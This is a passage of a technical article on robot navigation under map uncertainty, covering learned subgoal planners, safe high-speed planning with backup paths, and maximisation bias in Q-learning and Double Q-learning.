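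The optimistic planner did better on about a third of the maps, and it did better on average on maps with six plateaus. Lee and Ornik suspect that the additional plateaus create more ways around a blockage, so an agent loses less by backtracking and gains less by looking first. This is consistent with the two-road formula, in which a look is worth little if the other road is almost as short.

Another experiment used real terrain around Charleston, West Virginia, with three possible obstacles. Looking with λ = 3 lengthened the trip from 147.6 to 150.8 when there were no obstacles, and shortened it from 159.4 to 153.2 when each was present with probability 0.6. The placement of the obstacles favoured looking, because all three were on the optimistic planner's route.

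Lee and Ornik know of no way to tell from a map alone whether looking first will help. Users have to find λ by trial and error, although the planner is fast enough that they can try several values in simulation before a trip.

### Learning when a look is worth the detour

A robot can instead learn from experience when a detour to look around is worthwhile. Arnob and Stein (2024), in *Active Information Gathering for Long-Horizon Navigation Under Uncertainty*, trained a robot to do this in simulated buildings. At each step of a training trip, they calculated how much more progress the robot would have made if it could have seen a given unexplored region. They summed these gains over the rest of the trip to get the value of seeing that region. The robot learns to predict this value and subtracts it from the expected cost of exploring the region.

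In one type of building, a room near the start contains a map of the whole floor. The optimistic planner averaged 252 units, a planner that always fetched the map first averaged 258, and the trained robot averaged 228. In a trial that started close to the goal, the robot set off towards the map room but soon turned back, because the map was no longer worth the trip.

The benefit was greater in a building where two corridors were equally likely to lead to the goal and an out-of-the-way clue showed which one did. The optimistic planner averaged 543 units there. A robot that used learned predictions about unseen space but ignored the value of gathering information averaged 311, and Arnob and Stein's robot averaged 197.

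### Sending a scout

A vehicle need not make a detour to check a road if a second vehicle can check it instead. Nguyen and Akella (2026), in *Dynamic UGV-UAV Cooperative Path Planning in Uncertain Environments*, simulated a drone that inspects roads for a ground vehicle after a disaster. One strategy for choosing which road to inspect is to find several of the shortest routes and pick the road on the vehicle's current route that appears in most of them. Another is to pick the road on the current route that is least likely to be passable. On 100 urban road networks, a strategy based on searching from both ends of the trip gave the best results in most cases.

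A scout also improves the worst case. Nguyen and Akella (2026), in *Optimal UGV–UAV Cooperative Partitioning and Inspection of Shortest Paths*, consider k separate routes on which a vehicle discovers damage only when it reaches it. Alone, the vehicle has a competitive ratio of 2k − 1. With a drone, the ratio falls to

2(k − 1) × v / (v + u) + 1,

where v is the speed of the vehicle and u the speed of the drone. With five routes and a drone three times as fast as the vehicle, it drops from 9 to 3. This ignores the time that the drone spends flying to the first road and between inspections.

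A ground scout has to drive to whatever it inspects, so checking only what matters for the route saves effort. *Asymmetric Scout-Worker Reconnaissance for Route Validation in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes a small vehicle that tests a planned route for a larger one and looks for a way round where the larger one would not fit. When one passage on the route was too narrow, the scout drove about 170 metres, 71% less than it needed to explore the whole area. When two passages were too narrow, it drove about 287 metres, 52% less than for full exploration.

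## Predicting what lies in unseen space

A robot can often guess what is out of sight because buildings follow patterns. Corridors usually lead to other parts of a building, while many classrooms are dead ends. *Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty with Non-Local Information Informed Predictions* (Arnob, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose goal is about 100 metres away, in the direction of a classroom door. The route through the classroom looks shortest under the free-space assumption, but a planner that has learned to recognise likely dead ends avoids it.

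Arnob's example uses the Learning over Subgoals planner, which Stein, Bradley and Roy (2018) introduced in *Learning over Subgoals for Efficient Navigation of Structured, Unknown Environments*. The planner uses a learned estimate of where each way into unseen space leads, instead of assuming that unseen space is open.

### Scoring the edges of the map

A partial map has boundaries where open floor meets space the robot has not yet seen. Roboticists call them frontiers. The planner treats each boundary as one action, which is to go there and explore beyond it until the robot either reaches the goal or finds that this way doesn't lead to it. Four numbers describe the action:

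- D is the distance to the boundary over known ground.
- P is the probability that the space beyond leads to the goal.
- R_S is the expected distance from the boundary to the goal if it does.
- R_E is the expected distance the robot spends exploring and coming back if it does not.

The planner measures D on its map, and a neural network estimates the other three. The expected cost of trying boundary a first is

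Q(a) = D + P × R_S + (1 − P) × [R_E + lowest Q among the remaining boundaries].

If a fails, the robot is back at that boundary with one fewer option, and the planner applies the same formula to the rest.

In the two-road example, D = 0, P = 1 − p, R_S = 10, R_E = 16 and the ring road is 15, so the formula again gives 10 + 21p. Setting P to 1 at every boundary makes the planner optimistic, because the bracket disappears and the score is just D + R_S. Paudel and Stein (2023) did this to get an optimistic planner for comparison in *Data-Efficient Policy Selection for Navigation in Partial Maps via Subgoal-Based Abstraction*.

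As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose boundary A has D = 10, R_S = 20 and R_E = 30. Boundary B is certain to work and costs 45 from the start, or 55 from A after A has failed. An optimist compares 30 with 45 and chooses A. The formula gives

Q(A) = 10 + 20P + (1 − P) × (30 + 55) = 95 − 65P.

Trying A first saves 15 if A works and adds 50 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if P, the probability that A works, exceeds 50/65, or about 0.77. At P = 0.5, trying A first averages 62.5.

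The network doesn't have to be very accurate to be useful here. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate of 0.7 leads to the same choice as the true value would, but an estimate of 0.8 sends the robot to A and adds 17.5 to the average trip. A wrong choice adds little when the true probability is close to the break-even value. If the true probability is 0.8, choosing B adds only 2.

### Learning from buildings with known maps

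*Improving Reliable Navigation under Uncertainty via Predictions Informed by Non-Local Information* (Arnob and Stein, 2023) describes how to produce the training data. A simulated robot makes hundreds of practice trips in buildings for which the program has complete maps. At every step, the program checks the complete map for a path to the goal through each boundary. If there is one, the program records its length as an example of R_S. If not, it records the length of the round trip to the farthest reachable point beyond the boundary as an example of R_E. The network learns to predict these records from what the robot has seen so far. In Paudel and Stein's version, the input is a panoramic camera image facing the boundary, plus the relative positions of the boundary and the goal.

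These estimates are approximate even in familiar buildings. A robot that can see the back wall of an office from the doorway doesn't have to travel to it, so the recorded R_E can be too high. Training also penalises errors in R_S and R_E by their absolute size, which steers the network towards the median instead of the average and makes the distances too low when a few dead ends are very long. If nine dead ends each take 10 units of travel to explore and a tenth takes 200, the median is 10 and the average is 29.

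The formula also leaves out what the robot would learn about other boundaries from failing at one. The robot updates its estimates after it looks, but it doesn't choose its route to gain useful information. Arnob and Stein's later planner accounts for the value of that information, and sends the robot to fetch a floor map when the detour is worthwhile.

### Savings in simulated buildings

Stein and colleagues tested their learned planner on simulated robots in copies of real floor plans. Its expected cost was 21% lower than that of an optimistic planner that used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way to find shortest paths. Bradley (2019), one of the planner's inventors, reports the same percentage reduction in distance travelled in the thesis *Navigation of unknown environments using high-level actions*. Stein and colleagues also ran the planner on real robots, but describe its performance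 there only as "promising".

The original planner bases its estimate for each boundary only on what the robot can observe there. This fails when the useful clue is somewhere else. In one of Arnob and Stein's test environments, the floor near the start is the same colour as the corridor that leads to the goal, but the robot can't see the starting area from the fork. Arnob and Stein therefore turn the partial map into a network of points at junctions, dead ends and boundaries. A graph neural network passes information between connected points, so a clue near the start can affect the estimate for a distant boundary.

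They compared four planners. Average costs are in grid cells for the first two environments and in metres for the third:

| Environment | Optimistic | Learned, local clues | Learned, whole map | Full map known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork with a distant clue | 303.0 | 323.5 | 204.9 | 204.9 |
| Parallel hallways | 205.9 | 236.5 | 141.4 | 108.4 |
| MIT buildings | 45.0 | 47.9 | 40.8 | 31.8 |

In the parallel hallways, some rooms connect to the next hallway and others are dead ends. The two kinds have different colours, but the colour that marks a passage changes from map to map. The robot has to try a room, see where it leads and remember the colour.

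The MIT test is closer to ordinary navigation. Arnob and Stein trained the network on 2,000 trips in 56 floor plans and tested it on 250 trips in nine others, with simulated furniture in the rooms. The whole-map planner travelled 9.3% less than the optimistic one, closing about a third of the gap between the optimistic planner and a robot that knew the full map. The planner with only local clues travelled farther than the optimistic planner in all three environments. Predicting from the wrong information can therefore be worse than not predicting, even in buildings similar to the training ones. The 21% result came from a different test, and here the network's local information was little more than the type of space, the layout at each point and the distance to the goal, so the two results don't conflict.

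*Learning Augmented, Multi-Robot Long-Horizon Navigation in Partially Mapped Environments* (Khanal and Stein, 2023) extended the method to teams. Its planner gives each robot a boundary to explore and estimates which robot will finish first. It then plans for both the case where that robot's boundary leads to the goal and the case where it doesn't, and can reassign every robot in either case. Because the number of possible plans grows quickly, the planner uses only seven boundaries at a time and samples the possible futures.

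In 100 simulated offices, the average costs in metres were:

| Robots | Optimistic | Learned, without joint lookahead | Learned, with joint lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 206.9 | 159.8 | 159.8 |
| 2 | 167.6 | 162.0 | 145.3 |
| 3 | 156.3 | 158.2 | 149.1 |

With the full map, the cost would have been 129.5. Learning cut the cost by 23% for one robot, 13% for two and 5% for three. The reduction likely shrinks in part because a team can try several boundaries at once, so a wrong guess by one robot matters less. The learned planner did slightly worse with three robots than with two. Khanal and Stein attribute this to too little computation, since performance improved when they raised the number of samples per decision from 15,000 to 100,000.

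### Maps of likely dead ends

A robot can also store its predictions on the map. In *DR. Nav* (2025), Rajagopal, Chandra and colleagues divide the ground near the robot into squares 10 centimetres wide and give each one a probability of being part of a dead end. A neural network estimates these probabilities from camera images and laser scans. The planner scores each short path ahead on the usual criteria, such as collisions and smoothness, and adds a penalty for the dead-end probabilities along it. If every path looks blocked or risky, the robot turns back to a place where it can try another way.

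Each new estimate multiplies the odds that a square is part of a dead end. Starting from even odds, one estimate of 0.8 gives odds of 4 to 1, and a second gives 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. This is correct if the estimates are independent, but the map updates ten times a second, and successive images of the same wall are nearly identical. Ten estimates of 0.6, made in one second, would give odds of about 58 to 1, or a probability of 0.98. Rajagopal and colleagues limit how extreme the odds can become, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Structure over Reasoning* (2026), which uses a small vision-language model for navigation, also keeps probabilities for map cells but tempers the evidence so that repeated observations have less effect.

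DR. Nav's penalty depends on how likely a dead end is over the next few metres. It has no equivalent of R_E, so it doesn't account for how far the robot would have to come back. The user sets the weight of the penalty, and no single weight suits both a shallow alcove and a long corridor.

DR. Nav's distance over five replayed recordings from a four-legged robot was 559.5 metres, compared with 1,966.1 metres for the best of three conventional planners. This evidence is weak because a recording cannot show what would have happened if the robot had followed the planner's commands, and because Rajagopal and colleagues did not fully test the recovery system. The abstract reports a 52.4% reduction in time to goal, but the matching figure in the results is a path efficiency of 0.524, which is the ratio of straight-line distance to distance travelled.

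DR. Nav classified 83% of test images correctly as open or blocked, against 67% for GPT-4 and 33% for Gemini 1.5 Flash, both now old models. These percentages match five, four and two correct answers out of six, so the test may have been tiny. In one of four example scenes, DR. Nav failed to detect the dead end and entered it, as did all the other planners.

### Learning where to go next

*CORE Planner* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to choose the robot's next waypoint without first estimating P, R_S and R_E. The network learns by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for getting close to the goal and for finding new places to explore. Its input is a map of points joined by unobstructed straight lines. For each point, the map records the distance to the goal, how much unexplored space is visible nearby and how often the robot has been there.

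The visit count is meant to stop a robot from going back and forth between waypoints. Suppose a robot heads for waypoint A because it looks best. On the way, it sees something that makes waypoint B look better, so it turns around. Near B, a new reading makes A look better again. A planner that ignores where the robot has been can keep switching between the two indefinitely.

In simulation, a robot using the CORE planner travelled 681.1 metres in a complex indoor environment, 13% less than the 785.6 metres it travelled with FAR Planner, a conventional method. CORE's route was about 5% shorter in a forest and 1% shorter in a simple indoor environment. When CORE ran without the visit counts, the robot travelled 1,036.1 metres in the complex environment, and people had to free it five times.

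Kong and colleagues also compared the two planners on a real wheeled robot, placing the first waypoint behind a wall to create a trap. The robot travelled 109 metres without help when using the CORE planner, compared with 132 metres and three instances of help when using FAR Planner. They caution that irregular real obstacles can produce poor maps and cause the planner to fail.

### Predictions from language models

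Language models contain general knowledge about buildings and households, so a robot can use their predictions without training a network on similar places. In *Efficient Navigation in Unknown Indoor Environments with Vision-Language Models*, Schwartz, Kondo and How (2025) give a model a partial floor map and ask it to rank places to go next. The model can recognise likely rooms and corridors from their outlines. In simulated buildings with many dead ends, the method shortened paths by about 10% on average.

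Paudel, Khanal and colleagues (2026) use the language model for a narrower task in *Object Search in Partially-Known Environments*. Their robot searches a home for an object, given the locations of the furniture but not what is on or in it. The language model estimates the probability that each piece of furniture holds the object, and the planner combines these probabilities with travel distances in a version of the subgoal formula.

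The best search order depends on distance as well as probability. Suppose a mug is on a table 2 metres away with probability 0.2, or on a counter 10 metres away in the opposite direction with probability 0.8. A robot that goes to the counter first travels 10 + 0.2 × 12 = 12.4 metres on average. If it goes to the table first, it travels 2 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 metres on average, so it should start with the table even though the mug is less likely to be there.

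Paudel and colleagues tested the method in 150 simulated homes. It performed up to 11.8% better than asking the language model directly where to search next, and up to 39.2% better than an optimistic strategy. Its performance also depended on the language model and the wording of the prompt. Paudel and colleagues warn that a prompt that works well in one kind of environment may do worse in another.

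### Buildings unlike the training ones

A learned prediction is still a proxy. It reflects which ways led to the goal in the training buildings, and the same clues may mean something else in a new one. Paudel and Stein tested this with three kinds of maze. In the first, a green path on a grey floor leads to the goal. In the second, the colours are swapped, so a grey path on a green floor leads there. In the third, a green path runs to a random place. They trained a planner on 500 mazes of each kind and then ran all three planners, along with an optimistic one, in every kind. The average costs were:

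| Planner | Green path to goal | Grey path to goal | Random green path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 206 | 194 | 177 |
| Trained on green paths | 150 | 483 | 558 |
| Trained on grey paths | 619 | 154 | 419 |
| Trained on random paths | 232 | 238 | 180 |

The planner trained on green paths took routes 27% shorter than the optimistic planner's in mazes like its training mazes. When the colours were swapped, its routes were about two and a half times as long as the optimistic planner's. The floor in the swapped mazes is green almost everywhere except on the correct route, so the planner tends to try that route late. The planner trained on random paths had no reliable colour to learn from. It did no better than the optimistic planner, but it did much less badly in unfamiliar mazes than the planner trained on green paths.

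Results in offices were similar. A planner trained where hallways had grey walls and rooms had yellow ones averaged 443 in such offices, barely better than the optimistic planner's 449. When Paudel and Stein swapped the wall colours, it averaged 642, against 477 for the optimistic planner. The planner trained on green-path mazes averaged 1,668 in the original offices, 3.7 times the optimistic planner's average.

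A user can calculate from these figures how confident they should be that a new building resembles the training ones before relying on a learned planner. The green-path planner saves 56 in a familiar maze and loses 289 in a colour-swapped one, so it beats the optimistic planner overall only if at least 84% of its trips are in familiar mazes. The office planner saves 6 and loses 165, which raises the threshold to about 97%. To address this, Paudel and Stein let the robot choose among several planners, including the optimistic one, as it gains experience.

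Even in familiar buildings, a robot that chooses the boundary with the lowest score tends to pick one that the network has overrated, as the optimizer's curse would suggest. If the robot passes twenty classroom doors, one badly overestimated P can send it into a dead end.

### Keeping the guarantee of arrival

The maze-trained planner took very long trips in the offices but still reached the goal. In Learning over Subgoals, the network affects only the order in which the robot tries boundaries. An ordinary path planner takes the robot to the chosen boundary over known ground, and a boundary disappears from the map once the robot has explored beyond it. Since the building is finite, the robot eventually tries a boundary that leads to the goal, even if the network ranked it last. The optimistic policy reaches the goal for much the same reason.

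Many other learned planners have no such guarantee. Arnob attributes this to the lack of an explicit map, which would show where the robot has yet to go. *Comparison of Model-Free and Model-Based Learning-Informed Planning for PointGoal Navigation* (2022) points out a related weakness in a system whose network may place waypoints in unknown areas where the robot cannot reach them.

However, a map alone doesn't guarantee that a robot will reach its goal. The CORE planner without visit counts had a map and still needed help, because it could keep choosing places the robot had already visited. Kong and colleagues argue that their training process converges under standard assumptions, but this doesn't prove that the robot will reach its goal. Paudel and colleagues' household robot is guaranteed to find the object, because the planner removes each piece of furniture from the list after the robot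 has searched it, so at worst the robot searches everything.

The guarantee for Learning over Subgoals also requires the robot to eventually finish exploring a boundary, rather than turning back whenever its predictions change. The robot must also be able to return from each wrong choice. An explicit map makes this easier but cannot ensure it.

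## When a wrong guess cannot be undone

D* and Learning over Subgoals are guaranteed to reach the goal only if the robot can backtrack from a wrong choice. A rover that drops off a ledge may cut itself off from a goal it could have reached another way, and a drone that hits a wall may be unable to continue.

Suppose the last stretch of the direct road in the two-road example may hide a pit instead of a snowdrift. The agent falls in with probability p after 8 units, and the fall costs it K more units. The average cost of taking the direct road is then

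10 + p(K − 2),

and the ring road is better once p exceeds 5/(K − 2). For the snowdrift, K was 23 (8 back and 15 round), which gives 5/21 as before. If K is 1,000, the agent should take the ring road once p exceeds about 0.005. The optimistic agent still takes the direct road, because its estimate is 10 whatever K is. At p = 0.1, where its choice used to be correct, its cost now averages about 110. If no finite K is high enough, even the smallest known risk rules out the direct road.

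### Too fast to stop

Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable Collision States* (2004) named the states in which a robot will eventually hit an obstacle whatever it does next. A state includes the robot's velocity as well as its position. LaValle's textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 metres away. At low speeds, almost the only inevitable collision states are the collisions themselves, but the number of these states grows dramatically with speed.

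A robot that brakes at a metres per second squared needs v²/2a metres to stop from speed v, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Janson, Hu and Pavone (2018), in *Safe Motion Planning in Unknown Environments*, simulated a vehicle with a top speed of 9 m/s and maximum braking of 1 m/s². Suppose its sensor detects obstacles 10 metres ahead, and a wall too wide to steer around lies across its path:

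| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.5 | stops in time |
| 4 | 8 | stops in time |
| 6 | 18 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 40.5 | 7.8 |

At 9 m/s, the crash becomes inevitable about 30 metres before the sensor detects the wall. The highest safe speed is about 4.5 m/s (√20). If the vehicle takes half a second to react, the limit falls to 4 m/s, because it travels 2 metres before it starts braking and 8 more before it stops.

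These limits assume a clear view. A vehicle 2 metres from a blind corner can approach it at no more than 2 m/s, even if it reacts instantly and regardless of its sensor's range.

### Treating unseen space as occupied

The opposite of the free-space assumption is to treat every place as occupied until the robot has seen that it is free. The robot then moves only through space it has seen to be free, and slowly enough to stop within that space. If its sensors are accurate, its brakes work and nothing else moves, it never collides, whatever the unseen space contains, and it doesn't need to estimate any probabilities.

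Assuming that unknown space is blocked does not guarantee that the robot will reach its goal. Taken literally, the assumption makes any goal in unseen space unreachable, so pessimistic planners send the robot to a temporary goal, usually a viewpoint within known space, and plan again after it has seen more.

Avoiding collisions is also not enough where the robot could get stuck. From a ledge, the robot may see clearly that it can land safely on the ground below, but it also needs to know of a way out before it drops down.

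### A benchmark for safe robots

Janson and colleagues call a policy safe if its actions have zero probability of causing a collision in any environment consistent with what the robot has seen so far. The robot must therefore never enter a state from which a collision would be inevitable if all unseen space were occupied.

Research on the Canadian Traveller Problem often compares a traveller with someone who knows the whole map, a standard that a safe robot usually cannot meet. For example, if the vehicle with the 10-metre view knew that a 900-metre road was empty, it could drive at 9 m/s and arrive in 100 seconds, ignoring the time to speed up. A safe policy limits it to about 4.5 m/s, so the trip takes about 201 seconds however well it plans.

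Janson and colleagues therefore propose a different benchmark. It is the lowest cost of a trip planned with the complete map, on which every action is still safe given only what the robot would have seen by then. No safe policy can do better, and they prove that one can match it:

1. Guess what the whole environment looks like.
2. Plan the best trip for that guess, using only actions that would be safe even if all unseen space were occupied.
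3. Follow the plan until an obstacle appears that is not in the guess.
4. Revise the guess and plan again.

If the first guess is right, the robot achieves the benchmark. A wrong guess may lead the robot to take a longer route, but it won't cause a crash, because the safety rule doesn't depend on the guess. So the guess can be as optimistic as the designer likes, or come from a neural network that sometimes makes large errors.

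In their simulations, Janson and colleagues assumed that unseen space was free, except that walls continued for up to 12.5 centimetres past the edge of the robot's view. To check whether a state was safe, the planner tried three ways of stopping: straight ahead, turning hard left and turning hard right. This check can reject a safe state when only a different manoeuvre would work, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

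An earlier method learns the probability of a collision from 50,000 sample maps and weighs it against travel time. On 500 random hallway maps, the safe planner had no collisions, as its design ensures. The earlier method could match the safe planner's travel time only with a collision probability of about 5%. A vehicle with that risk on every trip has only a 36% chance of completing 20 trips without a collision.

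The safe planner also took corners wide, although nobody had programmed it to. A wide turn is longer, but it brings the next corridor into view sooner, so the vehicle doesn't have to slow down as much. In one maze, a wide turn revealed a dead end early enough that the vehicle lost little time.

These results come from simulations with perfect sensing and control. Planning took between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds per action on a laptop, which is a long time for a fast vehicle that can see only a short distance ahead.

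### An ambitious path with a backup

A planner that only plans within seen space has to end every path with a stop there. The need to brake at the end slows the robot along much of the path, even though it will usually have a longer path before it gets that far. Tordesillas, Lopez and colleagues (2020), in *FASTER*, avoid this by planning two paths for a drone:

1. Plan a fast path towards the goal, treating unseen space as free.
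2. Find the point where this path enters unseen space.
3. Find the last point before it at which the drone could still stop in time, using the v²/2a rule. This is the branching point.
4. From the branching point, plan a backup path that ends in a stop and stays within space the drone has seen to be free.
5. Commit to the fast path as far as the branching point, followed by the backup.
6. Replan during the flight. If no new pair of paths is ready in time, continue along the path already committed to, including the stop.

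The vehicle in the earlier example travels at 4 m/s, sees 10 metres ahead and needs 8 metres to stop, so its branching point is 2 metres ahead. It has half a second to see further and find a new pair of paths. As long as it does this each time, it never has to brake.

The proof of safety assumes that nothing moves and that the map contains no errors. Each newly committed path lies entirely in space that the drone has seen to be free. If the planner finds no new path, the old one is still free under these assumptions.

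In a test at a corner, the drone flew the part of the path it had committed to at 6.02 m/s, compared with 5.06 m/s for a planner restricted to seen space. Both were safe. Tordesillas and colleagues also tried flying the fast path without a backup, around a corner with an obstacle hidden behind it. The number of runs without a crash, out of five, was:

| Speed limit | With backup | Without backup |
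|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s | 5 | 5 |
| 6 m/s | 5 | 2 |
| 8 m/s | 5 | 0 |

At 4 m/s, the drone had time to replan when it saw the obstacle, so optimism alone did no harm.

They then compared planners in ten simulated forests. A planner that treated unseen space as free flew 105.3 metres on average, and one that treated it as occupied flew 155.8. Each reached the goal in nine forests. FASTER reached it in all ten and averaged 77.6 metres. It took 29.2 seconds, compared with 61.2 for the same group's previous planner, which kept its local paths within seen space. A real drone using FASTER reached 7.8 m/s, although an external camera system supplied its position.

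The backup protects the drone from crashes but not from detours. In a simulated office, a drone using FASTER entered a room and had to turn back. It flew 43.9 metres, compared with 41.5 for the previous planner, but arrived sooner, in 20.9 seconds instead of 29.7. A wheeled robot using FASTER drove into a dead end whose far end it couldn't see, then turned round and found another way. A vehicle that cannot reverse or turn in a tight space would have stopped safely but been stuck.

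*Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes SUPER, a newer system that uses the same two-path idea on small drones. Its failure rate was 35.9 times lower than that of the methods it was compared with, and it exceeded 20 m/s in real flights. According to HKU Bulletin's *With Flying Colours*, it plans both paths ten times a second and has a laser sensor with a range of up to 70 metres. A drone flying at 20 m/s can stop within 70 metres by braking at about 2.9 m/s², but stopping within 10 metres would take 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity.

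### When caution traps the robot

Pessimism can slow an agent down even when it doesn't make the route longer. Zhang and colleagues tested their drone planner, FLAP, in a winding simulated corridor against a pessimistic planner that flew to a viewpoint in known space, stopped to look, and then continued. The routes were almost the same length, 73.4 metres for FLAP and 73.1 for the pessimistic planner. But FLAP took 40.2 seconds and the pessimistic planner took 74.5, because it kept stopping.

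FLAP plans a path into unseen space but tries to make the drone look there before entering. It compares the drone's stopping distance, plus a margin, with the distance to the edge of the known space. If the drone has plenty of room to stop, FLAP doesn't constrain where it looks. As that room runs out, FLAP increasingly penalises paths that don't bring the space beyond the edge into view. It also chooses when the drone should look, preferring to look early. If the drone fails to get the view, FLAP replans immediately. Because FLAP enforces these rules with penalties instead of hard limits, it has no proof of safety like FASTER's.

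Looking is hard for a drone with a narrow view. It tilts forward to accelerate, which can point its sensor at the floor. Zhang and colleagues varied the vertical field of view of a laser sensor and compared FLAP with SUPER and with their own version of FASTER. The average flight times in seconds were:

| Field of view | FLAP | FASTER-style | SUPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 40.8 | 44.4 | 41.9 |
| 30° | 51.8 | 55.1 | failed |
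| 10° | 69.9 | 85.7 | failed |
| 0.2° | 155.6 | failed | failed |

FLAP succeeded in only six of ten runs at 0.2°. The FASTER-style planner handled 30° and 10° by limiting the drone's tilt, which also slowed the drone. SUPER probably failed because most of its fast path lay outside the sensor's view, so it could not find a backup.

A backup can also keep a robot from making progress. In another test, the goal was directly above the drone, behind an obstacle that its forward-facing camera could not see. The FASTER-style planner planned a fast path straight up into unseen space but could not commit to it, so the drone flew the backup instead. The backup hardly moved the drone and gave it no better view, so the planner kept producing the same plan, and the drone stayed safe but never reached the goal. The purely pessimistic planner was slow but reached the goal because it chose its temporary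 goals based on what the drone could see from them.

This is weaker evidence against FASTER itself, because the version that Zhang and colleagues built pointed the camera in the direction of flight, while the original points it at the place where the planned route enters unseen space. Pointing the camera there might have helped in the winding corridor, where the FASTER-style planner also paused in front of obstacles, but turning the drone sideways would not have shown it what was overhead.

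*UNSEEN* (Faraci, Camurri and colleagues, 2026) combines optimism and pessimism more simply. Its drone plans a route to the goal as if unseen space were free, then cuts the route off where known free space ends. It flies only the remaining part and plans again every two seconds. The drone also has to locate itself using a single depth camera, so the planner removes any point on the route from which the camera would see no mapped obstacles. A blank wall gives the camera nothing to track and may never be mapped as an obstacle, but it then remains unseen space, which the drone does not enter.

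The drone reached its goal without a collision in all ten real flights, through gaps between cardboard boxes. It averaged only about 0.1 m/s, against a limit of 0.7 m/s, partly because it was cautious about unseen space and partly because Faraci and colleagues limited its speed and acceleration to prevent motion blur. In a separate test without obstacles, a planner that did not account for what the camera would see flew much faster, but the average error in the drone's estimated position was 1.62 metres, compared with 0.57 for UNSEEN. An error that large could put a wall inside space that the drone has mapped as free, and no rule about unseen space would prevent the resulting crash.

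When obstacles move, stopping no longer guarantees safety. *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, by Althoff and colleagues, points out that in a crowd, so many states might lead to an inevitable collision that a robot avoiding them all has to stop and wait too often. Their method lets the robot accept a certain probability of collision instead. A project described by Inria, the French computing institute, guarantees only that if a collision is inevitable, the robot will be at rest when it happens, so someone may still walk into it.

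## Overrated actions in reinforcement learning

Designers make a robot optimistic when they have it treat unseen ground as free. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it can become optimistic without any such assumption. Because it chooses the action with the highest estimated reward, it is subject to the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high.

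Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every situation s. This estimate represents the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a and then acts as well as possible. When an action brings reward r and leads to situation s′, the agent moves Q(s, a) part of the way towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over the next actions a′).

The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Travel counts as negative reward, so a drive of 15 units has a reward of −15.

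### A junction with ten bad roads

Suppose an agent can either stop, for a reward of 0, or take a step, also with a reward of 0, to a junction with ten onward roads. Each road gives an average reward of −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1 from trip to trip, so the agent should stop.

If the agent has tried each road once, the highest of the ten results is on average 1.54 above the true value, so the best road seems to be worth 1.44. With γ close to 1, the next update gives the free step almost the same value, and the agent heads for the junction. More trials reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of their number:

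| Trials of each road | Average estimate for the junction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 25 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.05 |
| 237 | 0.00 |
| 400 | −0.02 |

On average, the junction looks better than stopping until the agent has made about 2,370 trips. If only two roads led on, it would look better only until the agent had made 64 trips. Reinforcement learning researchers call this overestimate maximisation bias.

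A real agent would return to the road it overrates most instead of trying all the roads equally often, and further trips would lower its estimate of that road. Van Hasselt notes in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that this can reduce the bias. But the agent then turns to the next overrated road, so the correction takes many trips.

### How the error travels backwards

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to analyse this bias. They considered m equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, spread evenly between −ε and ε. The value that Q-learning copies back to the previous step is then too high by an average of

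γ × ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1).

With five actions and γ = 0.95, this overestimate is 0.63ε. One step further back, the agent takes a maximum over values that are already too high and adds another 0.63ε. If this happens at every step, the estimate ten steps back is about 5.1ε too high.

The harm comes from unequal errors, which are largest where many actions look about equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expected this to be common in navigation, where several small moves often lead to similarly good places, and less common in games, where few moves are good.

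Small errors in estimated values can also mislead an agent in navigation. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and γ = 0.95, a reward 20 steps away is worth 0.358 now and one 21 steps away is worth 0.341, so an error of 0.02 is enough to make a step away from the goal look like progress. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that an agent with five actions and a 60-step route can be expected to fail if ε exceeds about 0.009. In their simulations of a robot steering round an obstacle, one type of network often overestimated values by at least 10, although the greatest possible reward was 1.

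Van Hasselt's roulette experiment shows how long the error can last. An agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away for $0. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning's estimates of the value of each bet were between $22.63 and $22.67, so an agent that acted on them would keep betting. With a learning rate that fell more slowly, the estimates were still about $9.60.

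An exploration bonus would have almost vanished after so many trials.

### Using a second set of estimates

Van Hasselt's remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates, A and B. Each experience updates only one of them, which the agent can pick at random. To update A, the agent does the following:

1. Use A to find the best-looking action in the next situation.
2. Look up the value of that action in B.
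3. Move the estimate in A towards r + γ × that value.

Updates to B work the same way with the roles reversed. A may rate a road highest because of one lucky trip, but B's values come from other trips, so that luck doesn't affect B's value for the road. At the junction, B's value for the road A rates highest averages −0.1, even after a single trip on each road. In the roulette experiment, Double Q-learning approached the correct values much sooner than Q-learning.

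The method can underestimate the value of the best action. B's estimate for the action that A picks is correct on average, but A sometimes picks the wrong action. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 8, and A picks the worse one a quarter of the time. The estimate then averages 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5, which is below the best action's value of 10. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average, and is too low on average whenever A might pick an inferior action.

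An agent can still choose good actions when its value estimates are too low. In van Hasselt's second experiment, an agent crossed a small grid where each step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. After 10,000 steps, Double Q-learning's estimate of the starting state's value was too low and hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, but its average reward was much higher.

### From Double DQN to current practice

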